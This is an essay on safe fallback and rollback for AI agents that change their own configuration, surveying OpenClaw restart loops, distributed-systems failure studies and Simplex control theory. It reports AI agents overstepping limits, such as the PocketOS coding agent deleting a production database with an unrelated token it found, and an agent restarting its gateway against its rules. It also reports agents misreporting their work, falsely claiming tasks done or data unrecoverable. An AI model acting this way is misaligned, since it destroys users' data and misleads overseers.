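P ran a repair tool that removed the bad entry. The gateway ran for about three seconds and crashed again, with the bad entry back in the file. According to the agent, its own session still held the wrong settings in memory, and OpenClaw wrote them back on restart. P then stopped the gateway completely, deleted eleven lines by hand and started it again. A fallback that restores a file has to first stop whatever might overwrite it, as in Cloudflare's November 2025 outage.

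The setting existed but belonged elsewhere in the file, and the editing command accepted it once the agent had looked up the right place. This is hard to reconcile with jzOcb's warning that the same command bypasses all validation. The command may have changed between the two incidents, or it may check only whether a setting is in a permitted place, which would let a nonexistent model name pass.

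In March a user reported a loop in which the agent itself repeated the fault. SynapseAI's *Bug* (2026), an entry in an online collection of fixes for agent errors, gives the steps:

1. A user asks the agent to set up a new model provider, and the message goes into a queue.
2. The agent writes the provider into the settings file.
3. The change triggers a gateway restart, which kills the agent before it has finished with the message.
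4. The message is still in the queue, so the agent runs again and returns to step 2.

Keeping an unfinished message prevents a crash from losing the user's request, but this is sensible only if the request did not cause the crash. The loop would end if the agent first checked whether the setting was already there, or if the queue stopped retrying after a few attempts. SynapseAI's entry suggests deleting the settings file by hand after each restart, or having the user make such settings changes. OpenClaw's later documentation describes a limit that stops a session after repeated failed recoveries.

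According to the entry, Owen, a coding agent acting for a user called Kenny, reported the problem on 13 March as issue 44705 on OpenClaw's public issue tracker. The entry is a second-hand summary and warrants caution. It states that the root cause was confirmed on the tracker but never identifies that cause, and an identical sentence appears in SynapseAI's *[Linux/systemd] Gateway restart from within agent session causes SIGTERM crash loop*. That second entry still gives the mechanism some support, since it summarises a different issue in which restarting the gateway from inside an agent's session killed the session and often started a crash loop.

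Two recovery mechanisms can also trigger each other. *How I Took Myself Offline* (2026), by Moto, an agent at West AI Labs, describes a gateway that restarted about 60 times in 31 minutes on 26 March. At 02:37 a nightly job had downloaded 1,266 code changes and rebuilt the program, but it lacked the administrator rights to restart the service, so the old version stayed in memory while the new one was on disk. The gateway's Discord connection was set never to retry, so errors accumulated about every 35 minutes until they caused a restart at 10:18.

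The new version had a stricter check for duplicate gateways, so it treated the old process as a duplicate and killed it. The server also ran systemd, a standard Linux service manager, which was set to restart the gateway whenever something killed it. Each new gateway killed the one before it, and systemd then started another. A person noticed at 10:49, and the gateway was stable by 11:20. A limit on restarts within a short period would have stopped the cycle, but the post lists this as a future fix.

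According to Moto's post, the first cause was a gateway restart at 02:01, which the agent ran from a scheduled session although its rules left restarts to its operator. The timeline doesn't support this explanation. The nightly job would have run anyway, and its restart half an hour later would still have failed for lack of rights. The post's main lesson, that agents should never restart themselves unsupervised, may be sensible, but this incident is poor evidence for it.

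### PocketOS and the deleted backups

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 when an AI agent destroyed it. The agent kept working and could answer questions afterwards, but it had also destroyed the backups stored in the same place, so the main failure was in the fallback.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, a company founder, describes how a coding agent deleted his company's live database. The agent, the Cursor editor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains,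 but Railway accepted it for every operation. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside the same volume. Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. The next morning, renters arrived to collect cars from Crane's customers, who had no record of the bookings.

Crane criticized Railway most harshly. It had let one request delete a production volume without confirmation, issued a token far more powerful than its purpose required, and kept backups with the data they were meant to protect. After more than 30 hours, it still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. He also blamed Cursor, because neither its advertised guardrails nor the project's written rules had stopped the agent.

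Others blamed Crane. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* criticised PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. One reply in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, said customers would be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Crane had given the agent a staging task, so TechSpot's criticism is only partly fair. The forum reply has a point, though, because the separation between testing and production depended on the agent not using a file it could read.

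Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway's staff knew about this difference, which an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. Railway extended the delay to the API after the PocketOS deletion.

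Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disaster recovery, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the website. So PocketOS seems to have had a usable fallback all along, but Crane didn't know about it, and Railway could not confirm it over the weekend when his customers needed it.

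### False reports and silence

An agent that can still communicate may report something false. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. The agents had email accounts, chat access and control of isolated virtual machines. One researcher sent an agent called Ash a fictional password in confidence and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher pressed further, it proposed resetting the whole email account, asked her twice to confirm, and wiped the email setup from its own machine.

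Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The agent had cut off its own email, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. It was reasonable for Ash to ask for confirmation first, but it asked the researcher who wanted the message deleted instead of the owner, who would lose the account.

In several of the eleven case studies by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. The researchers wanted to show that such failures happen and did not try to estimate how often.

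An agent's false report can also overstate the damage. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, and told him that nobody could restore it, but Replit restored it from saved checkpoints. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes a company spokesman who attributed the agent's answer to hallucination, a language model's tendency to produce false statements. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable data.

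Moto's gateway sent no report while its connections failed for almost eight hours. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" is an internal check rather than the outside signal that the word usually describes. Shapira and colleagues explain that the gateway prompts the agent every 30 minutes by default to look for anything that needs attention, and suppresses the reply if there is nothing. A user therefore receives no message whether the agent is healthy or down. Nex's failure, in contrast, appeared on a separate monitor within minutes.

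### What the accounts are worth

Agents wrote three of these accounts, and an agent reportedly filed the issue behind the restart loop. An agent cannot observe its own outage while it is offline, so it has to reconstruct the events from logs and its operator's account. The times in Nex's post are fairly trustworthy because they come from the monitor. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weaker evidence. In the reply that Crane presents as a confession, the PocketOS agent lists the rules it broke and admits to guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. But the agent wrote this afterwards, when asked why it had done it, and the reply may not describe what led to the deletion. The evidence for the deletion request is much better, because Railway confirms that it received the request and that the token came from a file on the user's machine.

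Several authors also had something to promote. jzOcb offers a protective tool, and Moto's post ends by recommending a product that West AI Labs is building to control agents' permissions. The self-published accounts are not always consistent. The owner of the locked server counts seven changes, two of them approved, but the post's list of seven includes neither approved change. PocketOS is the best documented of the real-world cases because the customer and the provider both published accounts, which agree on the main events.

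Incident registries do not always correct such problems. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an AI-generated entry that lists significant data loss, and its summary omits the recovery. The AI Incident Database mentions the recovery and describes the deletion as "reportedly" the work of the agent.

People rarely write up successes, as with the spacecraft and cloud failures. *Gateway Restart Behavior* (Cai, 2026) is a partial exception. A settings change restarted Cai's gateway in the middle of a conversation, and he wrote about it because the interruption surprised him, though the gateway was back a few seconds later. He also describes an OpenClaw update that passed its startup checks and then began to time out under ordinary work. He returned to the last-known-good version without trouble. OpenClaw restarts its gateway for every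 change to a plugin's settings, so uneventful restarts are presumably far more common than crashes, but none of these accounts includes a count of either.

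## Studies of many failures in deployed systems

Several research groups have collected dozens or hundreds of failures and looked for patterns across them. They studied large networks and distributed systems, in which many machines share one job, rather than AI agents. But many of the failures happened during planned changes, and in many others the recovery itself went wrong.

### Failures during planned changes

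*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed all 103 post-mortems that Google wrote about failures in its networks over two years. A post-mortem is an internal report on what caused a failure and how engineers fixed it. In nearly 70 of the failures, the part of the network that failed was undergoing a *management operation*, Google's term for planned work such as installing software, upgrading a router or replacing a component.

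The operation was not always the cause. Google upgraded some part of its network almost every day, so a few of the 70 may be coincidences. Coincidence is unlikely to explain most of them, because the study counted an operation only if it was under way on the same piece of the network. *CAPA*, a later Google paper, attributes at least 58% of outages in the company's data-centre networks since 2018 to management operations.

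Govindan and colleagues warn against calculating a failure rate from these numbers. Google doesn't write a second post-mortem when a known failure recurs, and the figure of 58 scheduled operations in a typical week leaves out some automated operations. That figure comes to about 6,000 operations in two years, which would give a failure rate of roughly 1%.

Some of the failures began with a faulty safety precondition. Before an operation, engineers estimated how much network capacity would remain, and moved users to other data centres if it looked too low. For work on one power supply, they planned to turn off 30% of the switches at a time and expected to lose about 30% of capacity, but lost more than 50% because of how the network and its power supply were laid out. During another operation, planned to last five days, failures in other cities sent extra traffic through the equipment. Govindan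 and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at every step, with a way to roll back if the risk rises. The program behind the DynamoDB outage checked its plan only once, and needed to repeat the check too.

Automating part of this work made Google's networks more reliable overall, but it also caused new failures. One script disconnected and reconnected links in a fixed order. Engineers had recently started grouping links in a new way that needed a different order, so the script cut a group of servers off from both of Google's long-distance networks. In a few other cases, automated software shut down every copy of the program that controlled a network. A rule that at least one copy must keep running would have prevented these shutdowns.

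A mistyped wildcard once took hundreds of devices out of service when the operator meant to remove two. For changes this broad, Google now requires two lists from separate sources, one of devices to remove and one of devices to keep, and its software rejects the change if the lists conflict. Before cancelling a token, an agent could similarly list the services that must still accept its requests afterwards.

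### Recoveries that failed

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular services from 2009 to 2015, found by searching the web for news stories and public post-mortems, 1,247 in all. These reports gave no cause for 355 of the outages. Upgrades were the most common known cause, contributing to 54 outages, which is 9% of the total and 22% of those with a known cause. The paper gives 16%, but that is a share of all the cause labels, and one outage can have several.

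Most of these services had spare components, but the spares did not prevent the outages. A spare helps only if the system detects the failure, switches over correctly and finds that the spare works. Each of these steps failed somewhere in the sample. One service did not detect that its certificates were expiring until they had caused a backlog. At others, the switch to backup generators failed. In another case, many data servers developed the same memory leak at once because they all ran the same software. An agent that keeps a spare copy of itself has the same problem, since whatever crashes the first copy will probably crash the second.

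A recovery can also do what its designers intended and still cause harm. In September 2010, Facebook changed a stored setting, and every client program that read it treated the new value as invalid. The clients tried to correct the error by querying a database. Their combined queries overwhelmed it, and the resulting errors triggered more queries. Gunawi and colleagues call this a "recovery storm". They give examples of each kind of failed recovery but no counts.

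Only 24% of the outage descriptions mention how the service was fixed, and 8% of the fixes mentioned are software rollbacks. This may understate how useful rollback is, because an outage that a rollback ends within minutes may never be reported in the news.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, counted faulty recoveries. They drew a random sample of 198 serious failures from the public issue trackers of five widely used systems for storing and processing data, and reproduced 73 of them. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of these catastrophic cases, the failure happened because the software mishandled an error that it had detected and could have survived. Only 25% of the other failures involved mishandled errors.

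Many of the mistakes were simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code ignored the error or only wrote it to a log. In 8% it shut down the whole cluster over a minor error, and in 2% it contained a programmer's note to finish it later. In one case of unfinished code, a user had to log in to 4,000 machines one by one. In another 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the fault. Such tests rarely need many machines, since 98% of all the failures could be reproduced on three or fewer.

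The group also wrote a program, Aspirator, that searches code for the simplest of these mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of them.

The 92% is a share of catastrophic failures, so it is weak evidence of how often error handling fails. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out all the errors that software handled correctly. Still, the 92% is far higher than the 25%, which suggests that the code for handling errors deserves at least as much testing as the code for normal work.

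A configuration change helped trigger 23% of the 198 failures. About 70% of those changes were valid, and they often turned on a rarely used feature. An agent that only checks whether its new settings are valid would miss failures of this kind.

### Two versions that misread each other's data

Upgrades caused only seven of the 198 failures, too few to learn much from. For *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore searched the issue trackers of eight systems for the word "upgrade" and selected 123 cases. They excluded bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version. The remaining failures occur only during an upgrade, often because the old and new versions have to work together.

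In about two thirds of the cases, one version misread data that the other had produced. The data was in stored files in 60% of these cases and in network messages in the other 40%. Network messages are a particular danger when machines upgrade in turn, because both versions run at once. In a typical failure, the old version of Mesos, a program that manages clusters of machines, saved its state without an ID field. The new version assumed every saved state had one, and the upgrade brought down every worker machine. In some other cases, standby machines did not help, because they ran the same new version and crashed in the same way.

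Zhang and colleagues classed 67% of the upgrade failures as catastrophic, compared with 24% in the earlier random sample. The gap may be partly due to reporting, since users may not have reported problems they could solve by returning to the old version, which would leave the more serious cases in the trackers. The underlying data is public, and sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary* records that independent reviewers reproduced the results.

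Testing two consecutive versions together can expose more than 80% of these upgrade failures. For more than 70%, the developers already had a suitable test but had never run it across an upgrade. A tool built on this idea found 20 new upgrade failures in four systems. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that has found more bugs, including six that crash the whole cluster and four that lose or corrupt data.

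*Upgrade failures in distributed systems* (2022), a practitioner's talk on Zhang's study, recommends testing the upgrade and the rollback together and deliberately causing failures during both. It also suggests keeping both versions running for as long as possible in the test, to give bugs more chance to appear. An agent that restarts on new software has to read the settings, memory and unfinished tasks that the old version saved. After a rollback, the old version may also have to read what the new one wrote, which a test of the upgrade alone would not check.

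### Settings that are read only in an emergency

Many systems check a setting only when they need it. The settings that control failure handling are not needed at startup, so a mistake in one can remain hidden until something else fails. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) calls these mistakes latent configuration errors.

Slides by Xu and colleagues give an example similar to an agent that can't report its own failure. When a program crashes, a short routine starts a second program that phones technical support. A settings file gives the second program's location. If the location is wrong, the routine prints "I'm sorry" and an error number, and technical support never gets the call. The code detects the mistake only after the crash, too late for anyone to correct it.

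Their tool, PCheck, looks for such mistakes when the system starts. It runs small checking routines that imitate what the code will later do with each setting, and watches for the errors that would result. In the example, a check could detect, without phoning anyone, that the dialling program is missing. In the group's tests, PCheck detected more than 75% of real latent errors, including 37 that nobody had found before, and 31% more than existing tools did.

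PCheck can't catch a wrong value that causes no error. If the settings file held a technical support phone number with one wrong digit, the program would dial it without reporting an error. The corrupted antenna direction on Mars Global Surveyor may have been a similar case, if the software accepted it as an ordinary direction. Settings like these need to be tested by their result, such as by making a real call to technical support.

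Checking settings at startup is also rather late for an agent, because the old process has already stopped by the time the new one finds a bad setting. It would be safer for the agent to run the same checks on the edited file before it restarts, and to cover the settings for its alerts and fallback.

### What the samples leave out

Like the case reports, these studies start from failures and don't count the changes that went well. According to Chameleon's article on UpFuzz, a 2026 tool, a large data centre can perform thousands of upgrades in a day, and most go unnoticed. With that many upgrades, even a few hundred serious failures could mean that upgrades are very reliable.

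Published outages are also a selected sample, because popular services attract more news coverage and some companies are more open about their failures than others. One service in the study by Gunawi and colleagues averaged 23 outages a year, far more than the rest, mostly because its owner announced them in press releases.

Independent data could correct some of this. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) provides open data on the availability of web, cloud and gaming services, and notes that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation like those public agencies carry out for cars. But availability data shows only when a service was down, so it can't be used to count the changes the service went through.

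Industry surveys can give very different numbers. In *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, Gupta (2025) gives human error as the leading cause of data-centre outages, at "85% by some estimates", and cites a press release from the Uptime Institute, an industry organisation. Gunawi and colleagues put human error at 4%, which is probably too low because they used the label only when a report gave enough detail. They did not assume, for example, that a person had caused "a configuration problem". Gupta's slide gives no sample or survey question, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

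No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to count incidents caused by changes that AI agents made. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary scripts. Gunawi and colleagues observe that automation reduces human error but moves some of the errors into the automation. In January 2014, for example, a faulty upgrade script at Dropbox reinstalled machines that still held live data. An agent can choose a different action each time, so its failure rate could be higher or lower than a script's.

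### The case against fallback

Some engineers conclude from failures like these that fallbacks are a bad idea. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses them. He uses "fallback" to mean doing the same job by a different method when the usual one fails. This is narrower than returning to a known-safe state or a last-known-good copy, but his objections apply to any recovery path that rarely runs.

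Gabrielson's everyday example is an airport whose information screens fail. The staff write the flights on whiteboards, which are hard to read and keep up to date, and someone may copy a flight wrongly. He accepts that the airport needs this plan but considers it "riddled with problems".

Software fallbacks have similar problems. A fallback runs only when something else has failed, so it is hard to test under realistic conditions. It may contain bugs that stay hidden for years, and it can suddenly put more load on a system than that system was designed to carry. The outage is then larger than the original fault alone would have caused, as happened with Facebook's database in 2010.

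Plushcap's *Amazon Builders' Library in focus 3*, a summary of Gabrielson's article, lists the alternatives that Amazon prefers:

- Make the usual method more reliable, so that it needs a fallback less often.
- Return the error to the program that made the request and let that program handle it.
- Send data to the machines before they need it, so that they don't have to fetch it during a failure.
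- Turn the fallback into a failover, which repeats the same job on another copy of the system.
- Make sure that retries and time limits don't turn into fallbacks themselves.

Google's experience partly supports him. While one router was off for maintenance, two copies of a control program lost contact with each other, and both became the active controller. A watchdog script detected and resolved this, but a bug left the new controller with wrong information about the network, and the site lost all its traffic. This recovery therefore made the failure worse. The traffic then moved to Google's other long-distance network, which gave it another route but overloaded that network for everyone already using it.

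Govindan and colleagues nevertheless call fallbacks "extremely useful". With every new technology, Google keeps the older method available and gives operators a "big red button" that switches back to it. The group agrees that rarely used code is dangerous, but its answer is to use the code more. Google tries to release new features and settings every week, partly to keep changes from becoming rare and their procedures from going untested. This is a good answer for upgrades but a less convincing one for the buttons, because the paper doesn't say how often anyone presses them.

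The best answer to Gabrielson is a return path that runs on a schedule whether or not anything has failed. Voyager 2's regular reset of its orientation works this way, and Facebook's "storm" drills are similar. But routine use tests only the conditions that come up, which is why Cloudflare's kill switch could still fail after earlier successes.

Frequent practice also has drawbacks. Upgrading one of Google's border routers could take more than eight hours. Moving users elsewhere for each upgrade would have left too little capacity, and the move itself sometimes caused overloads, so Google upgraded many routers while they were still carrying traffic. A large software change could take several weeks to reach the whole network because engineers watched each canary for days before continuing, and some failures still occurred during the canaries. If an older method is kept available, engineers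 must also maintain and test it alongside the new one.

A single agent has no spare capacity to cover its work during a drill. Returning to its last-known-good copy every week would interrupt that work, and each return would be another self-modification that could go wrong. An operator could reduce the risk by scheduling the drill for a quiet hour and staying available with separate access to the machine. Gabrielson's objection is weaker against a fallback that only stops the agent, since stopping needs much less code than continuing the work by another method. The operator would still have to test that the agent stops when it should.

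## Theory of when a system can still return to a safe state

A fallback helps only if the system switches to it while the fallback can still work. Control engineers, who write the software that steers aircraft and runs industrial machinery, can precisely describe the last moment when switching is still safe. Much of their method applies to a system that changes its own credentials or software.

### The Simplex architecture

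Engineers often have to choose between an old controller they fully understand and a new one that performs better but is too complicated to prove correct. *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) proposes using both, in a design called the Simplex architecture. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could not keep it safe. The simple controller can be as basic as a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, as in Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

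*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A checker then confirms in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final answer is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program.

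A monitor can't check a steering command this way, because it may be impossible to tell at the time whether the command is correct. Sha's solution is for the monitor to reject any command that might take the machine beyond the point where the simple controller could stabilise it. The monitor allows all other commands, even though some may be incorrect.

His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits the secondary one can handle. This design partly answers Gabrielson's objection that fallbacks are dangerous because they rarely run, since the 747's control laws had been in use for over 25 years and a simple controller is easier to prove correct than a complex one.

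### The recoverable region

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the limits formally. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint. The *recoverable region* $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. If it takes over at time $t_0$, then

$$x(t_0)\in\mathcal{R}\;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in\mathcal{R}\quad\text{for all } t\ge t_0,$$

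where $x(t)$ is the state of the machine at time $t$.

Consider a warehouse cart that drives towards a wall at up to 4 metres per second. Its simple controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. A cart moving at speed $v$ then needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, so at a distance $d$ from the wall it is recoverable if

$$h = d-\frac{v^2}{4}\ge 0.$$

At full speed the cart needs 4 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from the wall at that speed, its state is still admissible because it has not hit anything, but the state is no longer recoverable because the cart cannot stop in time.

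The monitor checks only at intervals, so it has to switch before the cart reaches the edge of the region. A common method is to shrink the region by the furthest the state could move between two checks, and to switch once the state is outside the smaller region. Suppose the monitor checks every half second and the cart can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The distance to the wall can shrink by 4 metres per second, and acceleration can lengthen the stopping distance by another 4 metres per second. In half a second, $h$ can therefore fall by at most 4 metres. The switching condition is

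$$h < 8\times 0.5 = 4.$$

When the cart is at full speed 9 metres from the wall, $h$ is 5 and the complex controller keeps control. Half a second later the cart is 7 metres away and $h$ is 3, so the monitor applies the brakes. The cart stops 3 metres from the wall.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a less cautious rule, in which the monitor predicts the effect of the next command and switches only if the predicted state is outside the region. With the cart 7 metres from the wall, the monitor would predict that it will be 5 metres away at the next check and still able to stop, so it would not switch yet. At 5 metres the monitor would switch to braking, and the cart would stop 1 metre from the wall. This rule lets the complex controller stay in control for longer, but it relies more on the prediction.

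In the same design, the complex controller regains control only after the simple one has run long enough to stabilise the machine, because switching back too soon could cause the two to alternate repeatedly.

Both switching rules require knowing the region, and Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call identifying it a key step. If engineers draw it too small, the monitor interrupts the complex controller unnecessarily, and if they draw it too large, the monitor switches too late. The cart's region assumes good brakes, so it would be too large for a cart with worn ones. Engineers often find such regions with a mathematical tool called a Lyapunov function, but Adhikary and Dey (2026) note that one is hard to obtain for control systems that include machine learning.

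### Applying it to self-modification

Sha applied the idea mainly to physical control, but in a dissertation Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) argued that it could combine any two algorithms to give a system the safety of one and the features of the other. For an agent that changes its own settings, the complex part is the agent and its new settings. The simple part is a small program that restores the old settings, and the monitor decides whether the change may start and when to abort it. A state is recoverable if the restoring program can still bring the agent back from it.

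Sha's rule about commands is the most useful idea to carry over. The agent has to establish that the restoring program will still work if its new settings are wrong, but it doesn't have to prove that the settings are correct, which may be impossible.

The analogy is weaker for sudden failures. A cart can move only so far in half a second, but an agent can go from fully working to unrecoverable in one request, for example by cancelling its old token when the new one is faulty. The monitor can't rely on a margin to catch such a jump, so it has to identify the irreversible steps in advance and check before each one.

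The monitor may also be unable to see the whole state. A cart can measure its distance from the wall, but an agent that gets no reply to a cancellation request may not know whether the token still works. The company that issues the token can also change its rules or revoke the token partway through an operation, whereas the laws of motion stay the same throughout a drive.

The two controllers in a Simplex design are also more independent than an agent and its fallback usually are. The cart's brakes work whatever the complex controller does, but a recovery program has a circular dependency if it needs the agent's old token.

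A token's expiry is much more like the cart. Its remaining life falls by exactly one minute per minute, so one can calculate when a restoration must start.

### The time condition

Suppose the agent's old token will expire soon, and restoring the agent requires that token. The old token must then last through the whole of a failed attempt. The agent first tests the new token, a supervisor may need some time to recognise that the test has failed, and the restoration itself takes time. A margin allows for delays and for clocks that disagree. Let $L$ be the remaining life of the old token when the operation starts. The safety precondition is

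$$L > T_{\text{test}}+T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{restore}}+M,$$

where $M$ is the margin. With 5 minutes to test, 5 to detect a failure, 12 to restore and a margin of 3, the right-hand side is 25 minutes. The agent may start with 30 minutes left, but it must refuse to start with 20.

| Minutes since the start | Event in the worst case | Life left, starting with 30 | Life left, starting with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
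| 0 | The test begins | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | The test ends | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | The supervisor recognises the failure | 20 | 10 |
| 22 | The restoration would finish | 8 | None, because the token expired at minute 20 |

These durations should be the longest plausible ones. If a restoration usually takes 4 minutes but sometimes takes 12, using the average would let the agent start some changes that it can't undo. Detection time is probably the hardest to estimate, because a fault may appear only during ordinary work, as with the OpenClaw update that Cai rolled back. If a fault takes longer to appear than the condition allows for, the old token may no longer be available to repair it.

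The supervisor can use the same numbers while the change is under way. A restoration takes 12 minutes and needs a 3-minute margin, so it must begin while the token has at least 15 minutes left. If the supervisor checks once a minute, it should start restoring at the first check that shows less than 16 minutes, unless it has already confirmed that the new token works. This is the same switching condition as the cart's, but it uses time instead of distance. Trial changes in real products set deadlines for the same purpose.

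The agent must allow extra time for a retry. In the example, a failed attempt takes 22 minutes and leaves 8, but a second attempt needs more than 25, so the agent must not try again. To allow for one full retry, it would have to start with more than 47 minutes left. Without that extra time, an agent that restores its old settings and immediately repeats the same change could use up the time before its token expires.

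Refusing the change doesn't solve the problem, because the old token will still expire in 20 minutes. The agent should alert its operators at once, while it still can, and prepare to enter a known-safe state. The condition is most useful for scheduling changes in advance. If a token lasts for months, there is little reason to leave its replacement until the last half hour.

The calculation also assumes that the old token will work until it expires. If the issuer cancels the old token as soon as it creates a new one, $L$ falls to zero at that moment and starting earlier will not help.

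### Quiescence

Replacing a component can be unsafe while other parts of the system are using it, even if there is enough time to restore it. In *The evolving philosophers problem*, Kramer and Magee (1990) proposed a model for changing part of a distributed system while the rest keeps running, and introduced a condition called *quiescence*. As Sokolowski, Weisenburger and Salvaneschi (2022) summarise it in *Change Is the Only Constant*, a component is quiescent if it is not doing any work and will not be asked to do any for a task that has started or is about to start. To achieve this, the system lets current tasks finish and holds back new ones that might need the component.

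The condition covers future work because a component can be idle halfway through a task. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, give an example with four components:

1. A web portal asks an authentication service for a token.
2. The service issues the token and becomes idle.
3. The portal sends the token to a processing service.
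4. The processing service asks the authentication service to verify the token, and then uses a database.

Suppose engineers replace the authentication service with a version that uses stronger encryption between steps 2 and 4. The service is idle at that point, and both versions work correctly on their own. But the new version can't verify a token the old one issued, so the task fails. Quiescence prevents this by requiring the portal and the processing service to finish their current tasks before the replacement and start no new ones until it is complete. The database doesn't have to be idle, because it never calls the authentication service.

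An agent's work has similar gaps. The agent may have uploaded half a file under its old token, or left a message in a queue, as in the OpenClaw restart loop.

Hayden, Saur and colleagues, in *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*, mention a known risk that waiting for quiescence, when every thread of a program has paused, could delay an update indefinitely. The old token also gets closer to expiry during the wait. If the token has 30 minutes left and the agent needs more than 25 of them after quiescence, it must become quiescent in less than 5 minutes. The agent should therefore check the time condition again after the wait.

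Researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions. Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues (2007), in *Tranquility*, argued that quiescence was too strict and too disruptive. Their alternative would allow the replacement between steps 2 and 4 because it assumes that the portal and the processing service use the authentication service independently, which is false in this example. Baresi and colleagues propose *version consistency*, which requires each task, including everything it asks other components to do, to use only the old version or only the new one. This safely allows a replacement before step 1, even if the portal has already begun the task.

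Sokolowski and colleagues observe that many updates don't change what a component does. In eight large code collections, at least 60% of updates were of this kind, such as changes to comments or variable names. Such an update can go ahead whenever the component is idle. In simulations of 106 business workflows, this reduced delays in finishing workflows by an average of 47.8% compared with earlier methods. The saving depends on recognising harmless updates, but a program can't always tell whether an update is harmless, so the method accepts only kinds of change already known to be.

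An agent that replaces its own software has a more basic problem, because carrying out the replacement keeps it active. It can finish its other tasks and save its state, but something else has to make the final switch.

### What no general check can decide

*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible live update, whether it is safe. The paper defines what makes a change to running software valid and shows that validity is *undecidable* in general.

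Baresi and colleagues offer a short proof for the case where the component is idle. A system computes $g(g(2))$, and its specification requires the answer 0. The old version of $g$ returns 0 for every input. The new version returns 1 for the input 2 and 0 for the input 1. For any other input, it runs some program $h$ and then returns 0. The system can now compute the answer in three ways:

- With the old version throughout, $g(2)=0$ and then $g(0)=0$, which is correct.
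- With the new version throughout, $g(2)=1$ and then $g(1)=0$, which is also correct.
- If the update happens between the two calls, the old version returns 0 for the first. The new version then receives the input 0 and runs $h$.

In the last case, the system gives the right answer only if $h$ finishes. A program that could judge every live update could therefore determine whether any program $h$ will finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in general.

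The result rules out a checker that is right about every update, but still allows one that correctly approves some updates and refuses the rest. Gupta and colleagues later developed conditions that guarantee a valid change in one type of programming language. Version consistency is another such condition. It excludes the problematic case above because the two calls to $g$ belong to the same task. It assumes that the new version is correct on its own, which someone has to establish separately.

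Limiting the kind of change can also make a proof possible. *Design and Analysis of a Logless Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (Schultz, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how a group of MongoDB database servers can change its membership while running. The group makes decisions by majority, so an old majority and a new majority could decide differently. The protocol prevents this by deactivating old configurations and allowing only changes in which every old majority shares a member with every new one. For example, a group of A, B and C can add D, because any two of the original three share a member with any three of the new four. It cannot add D and E together, because A and B are a majority of the old group while C, D and E are a majority of the new one.

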